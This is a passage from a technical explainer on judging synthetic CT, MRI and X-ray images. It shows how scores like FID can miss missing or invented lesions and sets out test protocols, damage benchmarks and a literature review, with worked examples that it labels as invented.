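Tushar and colleagues tested nodule detection when they built NodMAISI. They pooled six public datasets with 7,042 patients and 14,444 nodules. They outlined the organs with a program called VISTA-3D and each nodule with a simpler method that separates bright from dark voxels near its known location. They kept the autoencoder and generator of MAISI-v2 fixed and trained an added network that feeds the body and nodule masks into them. During training, errors in nodule voxels counted 100 times as much as errors elsewhere.

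NodMAISI had a lower FID than MAISI-v2 on all six datasets (1.18 to 3.05, compared with 1.69 to 5.21). The researchers then ran an established nodule detector on real scans from two datasets and on their synthetic counterparts. The table shows how many nodules the detector found at any confidence level.

| | Real scans | NodMAISI | MAISI-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **IMD-CT:** FID against the real scans | – | 2.62 | 2.82 |
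| Nodules under 10 mm found | 43 of 43 | 30 of 43 | 2 of 43 |
| 10 to 20 mm | 88 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| 20 mm or more | 60 of 62 | 57 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| **Duke screening:** FID against the real scans | – | 2.27 | 2.32 |
| Nodules under 10 mm found | 248 of 256 | 217 of 256 | 63 of 256 |
| 10 to 20 mm | 27 of 29 | 27 of 29 | 27 of 29 |
| 20 mm or more | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

On the Duke scans, NodMAISI and MAISI-v2 had almost the same FID, but the detector found 85% of the small nodules in NodMAISI's scans and only 25% in MAISI-v2's.

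Averaging over nodule sizes can hide faults too. On IMD-CT, the detector's average sensitivity was 0.69 on NodMAISI's scans and 0.68 on the real ones. For nodules under 10 mm, it was 0.45 on the synthetic scans and 0.82 on the real ones, while for nodules of 20 mm or more it was 0.79 and 0.61. NodMAISI's small nodules were too hard to find and its large ones too easy, and the two errors cancelled out in the average. When limited to one false alarm per scan, the detector found 42% of the small nodules in NodMAISI's scans and 91% of those in the real ones.

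### What a missing lesion does to training

Suppose a team trains a detector on 500 patches of lung labelled as nodules and 500 labelled as ordinary, but the generator left out the nodule in 120 of the patches labelled as nodules. The training set now has 620 patches of ordinary lung, 120 of them with the wrong label, so the detector learns to give ordinary lung a 19% chance of being a nodule. In use, it will raise false alarms in healthy tissue. If a hospital raises the detector's threshold to suppress them, it will lose the faintest real nodules first, because they look most like ordinary lung.

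An invented lesion without a label has the opposite effect, because it trains the detector to ignore something that looks like disease. In a test set, a detector that correctly reads the image is scored as missing a lesion that is labelled but absent, and as raising a false alarm for one that is present but unlabelled.

The damage depends on the task. Tushar and colleagues found that, when real training data were scarce, even MAISI-v2's scans improved a network that judges whether a known nodule is cancerous. The nodules in that experiment averaged about 13 mm, and MAISI-v2 omits fewer nodules of that size.

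### Lesions erased or invented in translation

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, showed how translation can change a diagnosis. They trained networks to turn FLAIR slices of simulated brain scans into T1 slices, and varied the share of T1 training slices with tumours from 0% to 100%. One of the networks, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired images, and its discriminator compares the output with the T1 training set. If that set has no tumours, the discriminator can recognise any image with a tumour as fake, so the generator learns to remove tumours, and if every training slice has a tumour, it learns to add them. CycleGAN also has to translate its output back into the original FLAIR slice, but this doesn't prevent the problem, because the generator can hide the information needed for that step in the output.

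CycleGAN's output contained more tumours when its T1 training set contained more. A network trained only to minimise voxel errors on paired images was the least affected, but it failed to produce tumours if its training images had none. The classifier that counted the tumours was only 80% accurate, so the exact rates are uncertain. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret such images directly.

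Commercial software can erase lesions that were absent from its training data. Fischer, Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of magnetic resonance imaging and deep learning-based synthetic computed tomography*, studied BoneMRI, which makes CT-like images of the spine from MRI. Its developers had not trained it on tumours inside the membrane around the spinal cord. In a small group of five patients with such tumours, every tumour was visible on the real CT and on the MRI that the software used, but none appeared on the synthetic CT. The tumour region averaged 464 HU on real CT and 21 HU on synthetic CT. Surgeons need an accurate value because a hard, calcified tumour calls for a different operation from a soft one.

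In other cases the input scan doesn't contain the information needed. Gkotsis, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images in glioma segmentation*, trained three generators to predict a gadolinium scan from scans without gadolinium. All three had an SSIM of about 0.95. The best one's average voxel error was 6.8% on a slice through the tumour but 17.7% in the part that takes up gadolinium. All three almost entirely missed a small lesion at the back of one patient's brain. In another patient they missed a small bright spot beside the site of an earlier operation, a possible sign that the tumour had returned. One generator drew a bright ring, typical of aggressive tumours, around a slow-growing one. *Simulating dynamic tumor contrast enhancement in breast MRI* describes similar failures, including invented bright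 regions and tumours that are only partly bright. More training data of the same kind may not fix these errors, and Gkotsis and colleagues suggest adding other types of MRI as inputs.

Average overlap scores can hide these misses. Gkotsis and colleagues trained a separate segmentation network on each kind of input.

| Input | Dice, whole tumour | Dice, part that takes up gadolinium |
|---|---|---|
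| No gadolinium scan | 0.875 | 0.434 |
| Synthetic scan, diffusion model | 0.874 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic scan, best of three generators | 0.876 | 0.739 |
| Real gadolinium scan | 0.878 | 0.745 |

The whole-tumour score can't be used to judge the synthetic scans, because the network did equally well without any gadolinium scan. In the last column, the best generator scores nearly as well as the real scan, although it was one of the three that missed the small lesions. Training a new network for each generator also lets the network adapt to that generator's quirks. *Exploiting Completeness Perception with Diffusion Transformer for Unified 3D MRI Synthesis* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which a network trained only on real scans outlines the tumours on the synthetic ones.

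Checks at known tumour sites cannot find a lesion invented elsewhere. If a matching real image exists, a program can search the whole scan in small patches. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, split each patch and its real counterpart into waves, as for a noise power spectrum, and measure their agreement at each frequency $q$:

$$\text{FRC}(q)=\frac{\sum \hat f_1\,\hat f_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum|\hat f_1|^2\,\sum|\hat f_2|^2}}$$

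Here $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums cover all waves of frequency $q$. Noise always reduces the agreement at the highest frequencies, so the program flags a patch only if agreement breaks down below a chosen frequency limit. Experts can set that limit from examples they have confirmed as false. In one image, an AI method turned a single loop of bowel into two. The team tested the method on scans restored from incomplete data, where the two images line up exactly. In image translation, a shift of a few millimetres between the scans could trigger false alarms.

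### When the checking tools are wrong

Segmentation programs and detectors also make mistakes on real scans. Tushar and colleagues show a real 4.5 mm nodule that VISTA-3D failed to outline when run automatically, so an empty result on a synthetic scan doesn't prove that a nodule is missing. Running the tool on the matching real scans gives a baseline error rate. On IMD-CT, the detector missed 4 of 195 nodules in the real scans and 27 in NodMAISI's synthetic scans, so its error rate on real scans explains only a few of the synthetic misses.

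Errors that the tool shares with the generator are harder to notice. NodMAISI was trained on organ outlines drawn by VISTA-3D. If VISTA-3D tends to cut off the lung next to a large tumour, the generator may learn to draw lungs that way, and checking the scans with VISTA-3D would not reveal the error. The detector was trained on scans from LIDC-IDRI, which is also part of NodMAISI's training data. Evaluators should therefore add a second tool trained on other data. A radiologist should review the scans where the tools disagree, and a random sample of the rest in case both tools are wrong.

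A detector can also accept a nodule of the wrong type. NodMAISI's masks specify a nodule's location and outline but not whether it is solid or ground-glass (hazy). If the generator produces a solid nodule where the real patient had a ground-glass one, the detector may still count it as found, although the two types differ in cancer risk and in how doctors follow them up.

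## Testing the metrics on deliberately damaged scans

Like segmentation programs, FID, coverage and other scores for whole sets need testing on real scans, because a metric that doesn't respond to a fault can give a good score to scans that have it. Researchers take real scans, add a known fault at increasing strength, and record which scores get worse. Dohmen and colleagues did this for SSIM, which compares two images. Two later studies did it for scores that compare whole sets, one using lung CT and chest X-rays and the other using brain MRI.

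### When a change counts as a detection

Almost any change to the scans moves a score slightly, so testers must decide beforehand how large a change in score counts. Seyfarth and colleagues published a repeatable rule for this, described below for lung CT.

1. Divide the real scans into three pools with no patients in common. One supplies the reference scans (267 scans), one the scans to damage (267), and one the scans to plant as copies (266).
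2. Draw a reference group from the first pool and 200 scans from the second.
3. Apply one fault to the 200 scans at four strengths, starting from the undamaged scans each time.
4. Score the damaged and undamaged versions against the same reference group and subtract. If a higher score is better, as with coverage, use 1 minus the score, so that a positive difference always means a worse result.
5. Repeat this with 20 different draws and take the median difference. To get a 95% interval, resample the 20 differences 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recompute the median each time.
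6. Score undamaged groups of real scans against each other 20 times. This is the real-real baseline, and its fluctuations set the threshold.
7. Count the fault as detected if the median difference is positive, the interval lies above zero, and the median difference exceeds the threshold.

If $E$ is the score, $P$ the damaged group, $S$ the same scans undamaged, $R$ the reference group and $Q$ the baseline scores, the difference and threshold are

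$$\Delta=E(P,R)-E(S,R)\qquad T=\text{95th percentile of }\left|Q-\text{median}(Q)\right|$$

The table shows an invented test of FID with five draws instead of 20.

| Draw | Undamaged | Blurred by 0.5 mm | Blurred by 1 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Median difference | – | 0.003 | 0.011 |

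Suppose the baseline scores are 0.018, 0.020, 0.021, 0.023 and 0.028. Their median is 0.021, and the 95th percentile of their distances from it is about 0.006. FID rose in all five draws at both blur strengths, but only the 1 mm blur exceeded the threshold. The 0.5 mm blur does affect FID, but an evaluator couldn't tell that effect apart from an ordinary difference between two groups of patients.

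The CT threshold may be stricter than intended. The researchers computed it from groups of 100 scans, while the damaged groups had 200, and scores for smaller groups fluctuate more. Some faults that the benchmark lists as undetected might therefore be detected with a threshold computed from groups of 200.

### Results on lung CT and chest X-rays

The benchmark has 233 settings, 153 for CT and 80 for X-rays. According to the published list of faults, 47 of these are controls that leave the scans unchanged, and the other 186 are actual faults. The CT faults include shifting every voxel by 25 to 200 HU, blurring by 0.5 to 4 mm, repeating slices, and enlarging or shrinking the lungs, heart or aorta by 5% to 30%. Other faults leave the images unchanged but alter which scans are in the group, by removing some kinds of patient, duplicating scans or planting copies.

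No score detected every fault. Directly comparing the distributions of voxel values was the most reliable way to detect shifts in brightness. If every voxel is 25 HU too bright, the whole distribution moves by 25 HU. FID detected these shifts less often with MedicalNet features than with CT-FM features, probably because MedicalNet's inputs are normalised scan by scan.

WAD-DIV, a diversity score from the same research group, detected duplicates most easily. It found them at the lowest level of duplication tested, when 90% of the scans in a group were unique. The score takes the distance from each scan to its nearest neighbours in the same set and compares the distribution of these distances in the real and synthetic sets. In an invented example with one neighbour per scan, four real scans have distances of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A synthetic set of four that contains one scan twice has distances of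 0, 0, 3 and 4. Pairing the sorted values and averaging the gaps gives (2 + 3 + 0 + 0)/4, or 1.25.

Recall and coverage generally changed only at higher levels of duplication. This may be partly because, for most extractors, the researchers enlarged the nearest-neighbour balls until two groups of real scans scored at least 0.95 on precision and recall, and larger balls hide gaps. On CT, FID with MedicalNet features was also less sensitive, as expected, because repeating randomly chosen patients has little effect on a set's averages and spreads.

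Mode dropping was hard to detect in both X-rays and CT scans. For X-rays, the researchers removed images with no findings, which are common, or images of enlarged hearts, which are rare. They had no such labels for the CT scans, so they reduced each scan to a coarse 16 × 16 × 16 grid, sorted the scans into six clusters and removed scans from the largest or smallest eligible cluster. Each grid cell covers about 2 cm of the body, so the clusters probably reflect body size and position more than disease. The CT result is therefore weak evidence of whether a score would detect a missing disease such as emphysema.

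The researchers also tested whether adding a second score to FID gives better predictions of how severe a fault is. They fitted a formula with and without the second score and measured R² on draws left out of the fitting. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average severity. For mode dropping in CT, FID alone had an R² of −0.10, worse than guessing the average. Adding a version of WAD-DIV that measures how spread out the set is raised it to 0.73. For brightness faults in CT, adding the average HU of the left lung raised R² from 0.12 to 0.90.

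These gains are probably overestimated. The researchers picked the examples after seeing the results of 924 such comparisons, and some other additions made the prediction worse. Two random groups of 200 from a pool of 267 also share about 150 scans, so the formula was tested mostly on patients it had already been fitted to. The formula can predict severity from a small, consistent change, whereas the detection rule requires a change larger than the usual difference between groups of patients. This may be why severity was predictable even though mode dropping was hard to detect.

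None of the scores reliably detected planted copies. This was almost inevitable because the researchers replaced real scans with copies of other real patients' scans, so the altered group still had real anatomy and realistic variety. A detector that searched the donor pool for matches did find exact copies.

Changing the feature extractor often changed the result for the same score and fault. In 105 of 279 comparisons on CT (38%) and 107 of 176 on X-rays (61%), the two extractors differed in whether they detected the fault or how strong it had to be for them to detect it. On CT, the difference was mostly in whether they detected it at all. CT-FM was more sensitive than MedicalNet to brightness shifts, poor image quality and distorted anatomy. On X-rays, the extractor trained on medical images detected milder brightness shifts, but the one trained on photographs was more sensitive to poor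 image quality, missing types of patient and distorted anatomy.

### Faults confined to a tumour

*Metrics that matter*, by Deo and colleagues, used brain MRI scans of tumours and blood vessels to compare image scores with a predicted segmentation score, which estimates how well a program could outline the tumour or vessels. Blurring the tumour borders left nearly all the image scores unchanged but lowered the predicted segmentation score from 0.948 to 0.845. Like a small nodule, a tumour border takes up too few voxels to change a whole-image score much, but a program that outlines tumours depends on it.

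Nishankar and colleagues tested whether a medical feature extractor solves this problem. They took brain MRI slices with tumours that experts had outlined and added noise either inside the tumour or to a healthy area of the same size and shape. They divided the change in score from tumour noise by the change from healthy-area noise, so a ratio above 1 means the score changes more when the tumour is damaged.

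| Noise level (brightness scale 0 to 255) | RadioDINO features | Inception-v3 features, same formula |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | no response | 1.13 |
| 30 | no response | 1.09 |
| 45 | 1.71 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 1.57 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 1.39 | 1.08 |

The paper describes this as sensitivity to subtle damage, but the RadioDINO score was zero until the noise reached 45, or 18% of the brightness range. At that level, the 95% interval for the ratio was 0.94 to 2.14, which includes 1. At 60 and 90, the lower limit was just above 1. The Inception-v3 score responded to weaker noise but changed almost equally for tumours and healthy tissue. When the researchers blacked out the whole area instead of adding noise, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.3 for every score, so deleting a tumour had about the same effect as deleting healthy brain.

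In another test, they put a black square of 64 × 64 pixels in the middle of each real slice. By their own score, the distance from intact real slices was 0.044 for these damaged slices and 0.073 for undamaged synthetic slices from their diffusion model. FID ranked the two sets the other way round, at 213 for the damaged slices and 68 for the synthetic ones. The researchers interpret their score's smaller response to the square as robustness to artefacts. But radiologists would not accept a brain scan with its centre blacked out, and a developer who used only this score could prefer such scans to intact synthetic ones.

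Damage to the whole image is much easier to detect. When the same researchers added noise or blur to 500 real slices, all ten scores they tested got worse as the damage increased. But noise and blur affected the scores differently. At a similar voxel error, precision fell to 0.38 with noise but to 0.006 with blur, probably because blur removes the fine texture that the features depend on.

### Faults that improve a score

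Deo's team also found that two faults improved FID, namely adding copies of training images and removing a rare type of anatomy. In the *M3-Score* study, the distance score also improved, falling from 0.073 to 0.017, when near-copies of real slices replaced half of the synthetic ones. Removing rare cases can improve FID if the generator draws them badly, because doing so removes some of the generator's worst images.

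The segmentation test missed both faults. A copied scan is easy to outline because it is real, and a program cannot fail on images of patients who are missing from the set. Task tests and set-level scores therefore miss different faults. The study's diversity scores were also limited. The Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, responded little to duplicates. Recall helped detect some removed groups, but in Seyfarth and colleagues' benchmark it responded more clearly to duplicates than to missing groups. The two studies used different scans, features and ways of removing groups, so neither establishes how recall behaves in general.

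Deo's team then compared real generators, including a GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is an autoencoder trained so that its decoder can also turn random numbers into new images. The GAN beat the VAE on several distance scores, but its predicted segmentation score was 0.67, compared with 0.86 for the VAE. If those predictions were right, a team that relied on the distances to choose a generator of scans for training a segmentation program would have chosen the wrong one.

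### Whether a score changes in proportion to the harm

A score can also change too much when a scan is altered harmlessly. Konz and colleagues proposed that when damage increases a distance, performance on the task should fall by about the same factor. If the distance doubles, for example, the overlap between a program's outlines and the correct ones should roughly halve. They blurred or sharpened translated scans and measured both the distance and the overlap.

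For spine CT made from MRI, FRD and the distance based on RadImageNet features followed the changes in how well a program could outline the bones, while FID was less sensitive. For brain tumours, the changes to the images hardly affected segmentation, but most distances other than FRD rose. On abdominal scans, every distance except FID was too sensitive. The researchers, who developed FRD, conclude that it matches the harm to segmentation best overall.

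The brain result seems to conflict with Deo's, where blurring only the tumour borders lowered the predicted score by about a tenth. Different starting scores may explain this. The segmentation network in Konz and colleagues' test scored only 0.36 on the translated brain scans before any damage, so its score could not fall much further, while Deo's predicted score started at 0.948. A test of this kind needs a program that works well on undamaged scans.

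The same team also tested changes that people could hardly see. They altered medical images in seven datasets, including brain CT and brain MRI, by tiny amounts chosen to mislead a particular classifier, which then often gave the wrong answer. FRD rose in almost all the tests, so texture measurements can reveal differences that a reader study would miss. Generators' errors aren't chosen to mislead a classifier, so this is a worst case.

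### Which check detects which fault

The table combines these tests with results from earlier sections. Each check in the second column responded to the fault under the conditions tested, but may not do so for another organ or scanner.

| Fault | Checks that detected it | Checks that missed it, responded weakly or improved |
|---|---|---|
| All voxels too bright or too dark | Distribution of HU values; average HU per organ | Features from scans normalised one by one |
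| Blur or noise over the whole image | Nearly every score, if strong enough | Noise adds apparent variety to MS-SSIM |
| Blurred tumour borders | Predicted segmentation score | Nearly all image scores |
| Noise inside a tumour | Inception-v3 features; RadioDINO features if the noise is strong | RadioDINO features if the noise is mild |
| Duplicates within the set | WAD-DIV | FID with MedicalNet features; recall and coverage at low strength; Vendi Score |
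| A kind of patient missing | Counts by subgroup; recall in some tests | FID, which can improve; segmentation score |
| Copies of training patients | Copy detector | FID and coverage, which can improve; segmentation score |
| Distorted anatomy | CT-FM features; organ volumes and anatomical rules | MedicalNet features more often than CT-FM |
| Missing nodule | Detector run at the requested location | FID, which was almost equal for NodMAISI and MAISI-v2 on the Duke scans |

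Finding all these faults takes at least four kinds of evidence: voxel values, a search for copies, counts of patients by subgroup, and a test of the lesion or task. FID can't replace any of them, but it is useful for detecting broad changes between versions of one generator.

### Limits of artificial faults

A generator's errors may not look like added blur or noise. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, four radiologists compared synthetic tumour MRI with the real scans. All four judged that the differences would have a major clinical impact in four cases. Three of those synthetic scans were visibly poor. The fourth looked as good as the real one but showed the tumour in the wrong place and with the wrong extent. Tests that damage scans only by making them look worse don't show whether a metric can detect this kind of error.

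Seyfarth and colleagues applied one fault at a time, but a real generator may smooth the texture, copy some patients and omit others all at once. These faults can offset one another in a score. For example, copies can lower an FID that poor texture has raised. The researchers also started from real scans, whereas a synthetic set already differs from the real one before any fault is applied. None of their CT faults removed or added a nodule, so the benchmark can't show which scores would have detected MAISI-v2's missing nodules.

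Deo's segmentation score has another weakness: it is predicted by a model. If the model associates blurred borders with poor segmentation, its predicted score may fall more than a segmentation program's real accuracy would. The model may also be less accurate on synthetic scans than on the real scans it was trained on. The drop from 0.948 to 0.845 and the gap between the GAN and the VAE are therefore estimates, which an evaluator could check by running a segmentation program on scans with known correct outlines.

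An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by adding a damage test that suits the intended use. For a nodule detector, the evaluator could take 200 real chest CTs with outlined nodules, replace the nodules with nearby lung texture in 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the scans, and apply the detection rule to every score the developer reports. If a score does not get worse when all the nodules are removed, a good score for the synthetic set is not evidence that it contains nodules.

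## Testing synthetic scans on the task they are meant for

Image scores are indirect evidence of usefulness, and the right direct test depends on what the scans are for. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That* (2026) separates three purposes: sharing data so that outsiders can repeat an analysis, adding to a training set, and making a statistical estimate more precise. Before sharing synthetic scans, a team can run the planned analysis on both the real and the synthetic scans and check that the conclusions match. Testing scans meant for training takes a longer experiment. For a nodule detector, the team can train it with and without the synthetic scans, then count the nodules that each version finds in real patients.

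### The train-and-test protocol

1. Divide the real scans by patient into training, validation and test groups, and add test scans from at least one hospital that supplied no training scans.
2. Fit the generator on the training patients only. The same goes for its autoencoder and any filter that discards bad synthetic scans.
3. Train the task model on real scans, on synthetic scans and on a mixture, with ordinary augmentation and extra real scans as comparisons.
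4. Choose all settings, such as the ratio of synthetic to real scans, on the validation patients.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that fix chance events such as the order in which the model sees the scans.
6. Run the finished models on the test scans once, and report the results for each subgroup as well as overall.

Step 2 is easy to break by accident. If a generator was trained on scans of the test patients, it can produce near-copies of those scans, with labels, and the task model then in effect trains on its test data. Teams that download a trained generator should compare its list of training data with their test set, because many studies in this field use the same few public collections, such as LIDC-IDRI for lung nodules and BraTS for brain tumours.

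The table shows invented results for step 3. Ordinary augmentation means flipping, rotating or changing the contrast of real scans, which costs almost nothing.

| Training data | Nodules found, at one false alarm per scan |
|---|---|
| 500 real scans | 72% |
| 500 real scans with ordinary augmentation | 77% |
| 1,000 synthetic scans | 61% |
| 500 real and 1,000 synthetic scans | 76% |
| 500 real scans with ordinary augmentation, and 1,000 synthetic scans | 78% |
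| 1,000 real scans with ordinary augmentation | 84% |

A developer who published only the first and fourth rows would claim a four-point gain. Compared with ordinary augmentation, the gain is one point, while 500 more real patients would add seven points. Every version should also train for the same number of steps, or the larger sets may score higher just because the model trained for longer.

In *The Beauty or the Beast*, Xing, Nan and colleagues (2023) compared synthetic images with ordinary augmentation for training a classifier on microscope images of tissue. The classifier identified 84.2% of the images correctly after training on real ones. Adding synthetic images from a latent diffusion model raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points and ordinary augmentation raised it by 4.1, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The diffusion model needed far more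 computing, and the researchers questioned whether it was worthwhile.

Choosing settings on the test set inflates the result. Suppose five ratios of synthetic to real scans work equally well, and chance moves each measured score by about 1.5 points. The highest of the five scores will then be about 1.7 points too high on average.

Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how large such chance movements are. In an invented example, five runs on real scans score 0.83, 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, and five runs with synthetic scans added score 0.85, 0.86, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.88. The averages are 0.850 and 0.864, and the gap between them is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. A developer who ran each version once could have reported anything from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.02. Repeated runs measure only the randomness of training. The limited number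 of test patients adds uncertainty that needs its own margin of error, which the evaluator can get by resampling the patients.

### Why the test scans should come from elsewhere

Xing's team also trained generators on chest X-rays of children from one hospital in Guangzhou. Most of the normal X-rays had a letter R in roughly the same place, so a network could identify many healthy children from the letter alone. The team trained classifiers on only synthetic images, then adjusted just the last layer on half of the real training images. The classifier first trained on GAN images scored 1.8 points higher than one trained on real images.

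The GAN had learned to reproduce the letter. When the researchers cropped the text out of all the images and repeated the experiment, the classifier trained on the GAN's images scored 13.3 points below the one trained on real images. The diffusion model had reproduced the letters poorly, and the classifier trained on its images scored 0.6 points below.

The letter appeared in both the training and test images, so testing within the same dataset rewarded the generator for copying a flaw. X-rays from a hospital that places its markers differently would probably have revealed the problem. According to Killeen and colleagues, studies have found that controlled trials can overestimate the performance of medical AI by 20% or more, partly because many evaluations use data from only a few institutions.

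### A better total with a worse subgroup

In an invented example, a test set contains 1,000 cancers, 50 of them of a rare type. The table compares a detector trained only on real scans with one trained on real and synthetic scans, both set to the same false-alarm rate.

| | Real scans | Real and synthetic scans |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers found | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 820 of 1,000 (82%) |
| Common types | 765 of 950 (81%) | 792 of 950 (83%) |
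| Rare type | 35 of 50 (70%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |

The detector finds 20 more cancers in total but seven fewer of the rare type. This could happen if the generator doesn't produce the rare type. If 5% of the cancers in the real training set are of that type and the team doubles the number of cancers with synthetic scans that include none, the share falls to 2.5%. The rare type then has less influence on what the detector learns.

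The two totals are not enough to tell whether the loss is real. If the new detector missed seven rare cancers that the old one found, and found none that the old one missed, a difference that lopsided would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time. If it missed 12 and found five that the old one missed, the figure would be 14%. The developer should therefore report how many cancers only the old detector found and how many only the new one found. The same applies to the gain of 20, because if the new detector found 60 cancers that the old one missed but missed 40 that the old one found, the evidence for an improvement would be borderline.

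With only 50 cases, a test would usually miss a fall from 70% to 60%, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that no such fall occurred. Before the test, the team should name the subgroups and the largest loss it would accept in each. A hospital might reasonably refuse the new detector if the rare type is the most dangerous, or accept it if another test finds that type anyway.

### What 160 studies found

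Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images*, reviewed 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025 that trained a diagnostic or follow-up model on synthetic medical images and measured its performance. Forty-seven of the studies did not assess the quality of the images. Human readers judged the images in 50 studies, and 101 studies used automated scores; 38 studies used both methods. The most common approach was to use a single score, usually FID, for the distance between the real and synthetic image sets.

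The reviewers calculated the relative change in each model's performance compared with a model trained on real images in the same study. The last column shows what each change would mean for a model that scores 0.80 on real images.

| Training data | Measure | Median change | 0.80 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Dice (overlap of outlines) | −10.2% | 0.72 |
| Real and synthetic | Dice | +1.2% | 0.81 |
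| Real and synthetic | Accuracy | +4.3% | 0.83 |
| Real and synthetic | Sensitivity | +5.3% | 0.84 |
| Real and synthetic | Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | +7.8% | 0.86 |
| Real and synthetic | Specificity | +1.5% | 0.81 |

Synthetic images therefore worked better when added to real scans than when replacing them, and they helped classifiers more than they helped programs that outline lesions. The reviewers suggest that outlining may gain less because it needs lesion borders that match the labels exactly.

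A new project will probably see smaller gains than these. The reviewers used models trained on the original images without ordinary augmentation as the baseline, so flips and rotations might have produced some of the same improvement. Studies that found no benefit from synthetic images are also less likely to be published. More than 80% of the studies did not fully report sample sizes and variation, so the medians give a comparison on 50 patients the same weight as one on 5,000, and a study with many comparisons counts several times in them.

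The reviewers rated the risk of bias as a low concern in 60 studies, some concern in 67 and a high concern in 33. Statistical reporting was the weakest area, with 79 studies rated as high concern, and the reviewers also questioned how well some studies had separated the generator's data from the validation data. These ratings are rough because the reviewers had to devise their own criteria, and the two raters agreed on only 55% of the ratings before discussing them.

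The review covers X-rays, skin photographs and other images as well as CT and MRI. Of its studies, 119 used GANs and 28 used diffusion models. It excluded studies that translated one kind of scan into another. The review provides good evidence that synthetic images rarely replace real ones, but weaker evidence about what a current CT or MRI generator would add.

### Whether image scores predict the gain

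Training a task model many times takes a lot of computation, so developers would like to compare generators by their image scores and test only the one that scores best on the task itself. This works only if generators with better image scores also produce better task results.

Experiments by Xing's team in 2023 gave early evidence that a better FID doesn't guarantee more useful training images. On the cropped X-rays, the GAN had a much better FID than the diffusion model (14 against 39), and on the uncropped ones its images fooled more readers. Yet adding the diffusion model's images raised the classifier's accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 1.4 for the GAN's. On the tissue images, the diffusion model had both the best FID and the largest gain of the three generators. But ordinary augmentation did at least as well with an FID of 186, about three times as bad, because flipping and recolouring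 images changes the features that FID compares while still giving the classifier useful training examples. The evidence is thin because the study compared three generators and, for the X-rays, the team picked its final classifiers using only 16 validation images.

In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, presented at a medical imaging conference in July 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 24 versions of three generators of retinal images. The training set of retinal photographs had 78,537 images without suspected glaucoma and only 2,616 with it. The researchers trained a GAN on the suspected-glaucoma images, saved it at ten stages of training, and used each saved version to make 75,921 more, enough to balance the set. They then trained two classifiers on each enlarged set and tested them on real photographs.

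To compare the two rankings, they used Kendall's τ. It takes every pair of generator versions and counts the pairs that both measures put in the same order, $C$, and in opposite orders, $D$:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Lower FIDs and higher classification scores are better, so a useful FID would give a τ near −1. For the GAN, τ was +0.69, which means that in 38 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten versions, the version with the worse FID produced the better classifiers. Six other distance scores did no better, including one that used a feature extractor trained on retinal images. They mostly ranked the versions as FID did, so a developer who reports several such scores may add little evidence by doing so.

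The researchers do not claim to know why the relationship reversed, but they suggest a loss of variety, too few difficult cases, or images that did not quite match their labels. The design may also have contributed, because every synthetic image carried the glaucoma label. A classifier can learn to recognise crude synthetic images as a separate group without changing how it classifies real photographs, but convincing ones with slightly wrong signs of disease would affect how it classifies both. A team can reduce this risk by generating images for every class.

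For the two diffusion models, one for retinal photographs and one for cross-sections of the retina, a better FID was only weakly associated with a better classifier. FID ranked 13 of 21 pairs of model versions correctly for the photographs and 12 of 21 for the cross-sections. Neither result was significant, but with seven versions of each model, τ would have had to reach about −0.7 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderately useful relationship. The strong result comes from one GAN at ten stages of a single training run, so it shows that a better FID can go with a worse classifier, but not that this is usual.

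### The ecological fallacy

Pooling results from several generators can make a quality score look more useful than it is. OC Academy's *Why Synthetic Radiomics Data Fails Clinical Validation* describes a study that García-Hidalgo and colleagues published in *European Radiology* in June 2026. They used three generators on 50 public tables of radiomic features and compared five quality scores with the change in a model's performance in a simulated external validation, a test on patients from elsewhere. Quality and performance had a moderate correlation across all the results, but the correlation disappeared within each generator.

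An invented example shows how both can be true. Each generator makes data for three datasets, and a higher quality score is better.

| Generator | Quality scores | Change in performance, in points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | −3, 0, −3 | 0 |
| B | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | −1, +2, −1 | 0 |
| C | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | +1, +4, +1 | 0 |
| All nine results | | | 0.72 |

The overall correlation exists only because generator C both scores higher and helps more than generator A. The table gives no evidence that raising C's quality score from 0.80 to 0.90 would help, and a developer who keeps tuning C to improve its score would be wasting effort. Assuming that a pattern between groups also holds within them is called the ecological fallacy.

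In this example the score would at least identify the best generator, but in the study it did not do so reliably. Choosing the generator by its quality score gave worse results than training on real data alone. The researchers also compared only three generators, so any other difference between the three could explain the difference they found, however many datasets they use.

This study used tables of radiomic features, not images, so it is only indirect evidence about synthetic scans. The direct evidence from CT and MRI is mixed. Some distances tracked task performance in Konz and colleagues' tests, but several gave better scores to the wrong generator in Deo and colleagues' study. A developer can use image scores to discard obviously broken generators, but should run the task test on several of the remaining ones, not just the one with the best score.

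### When synthetic scans are the test

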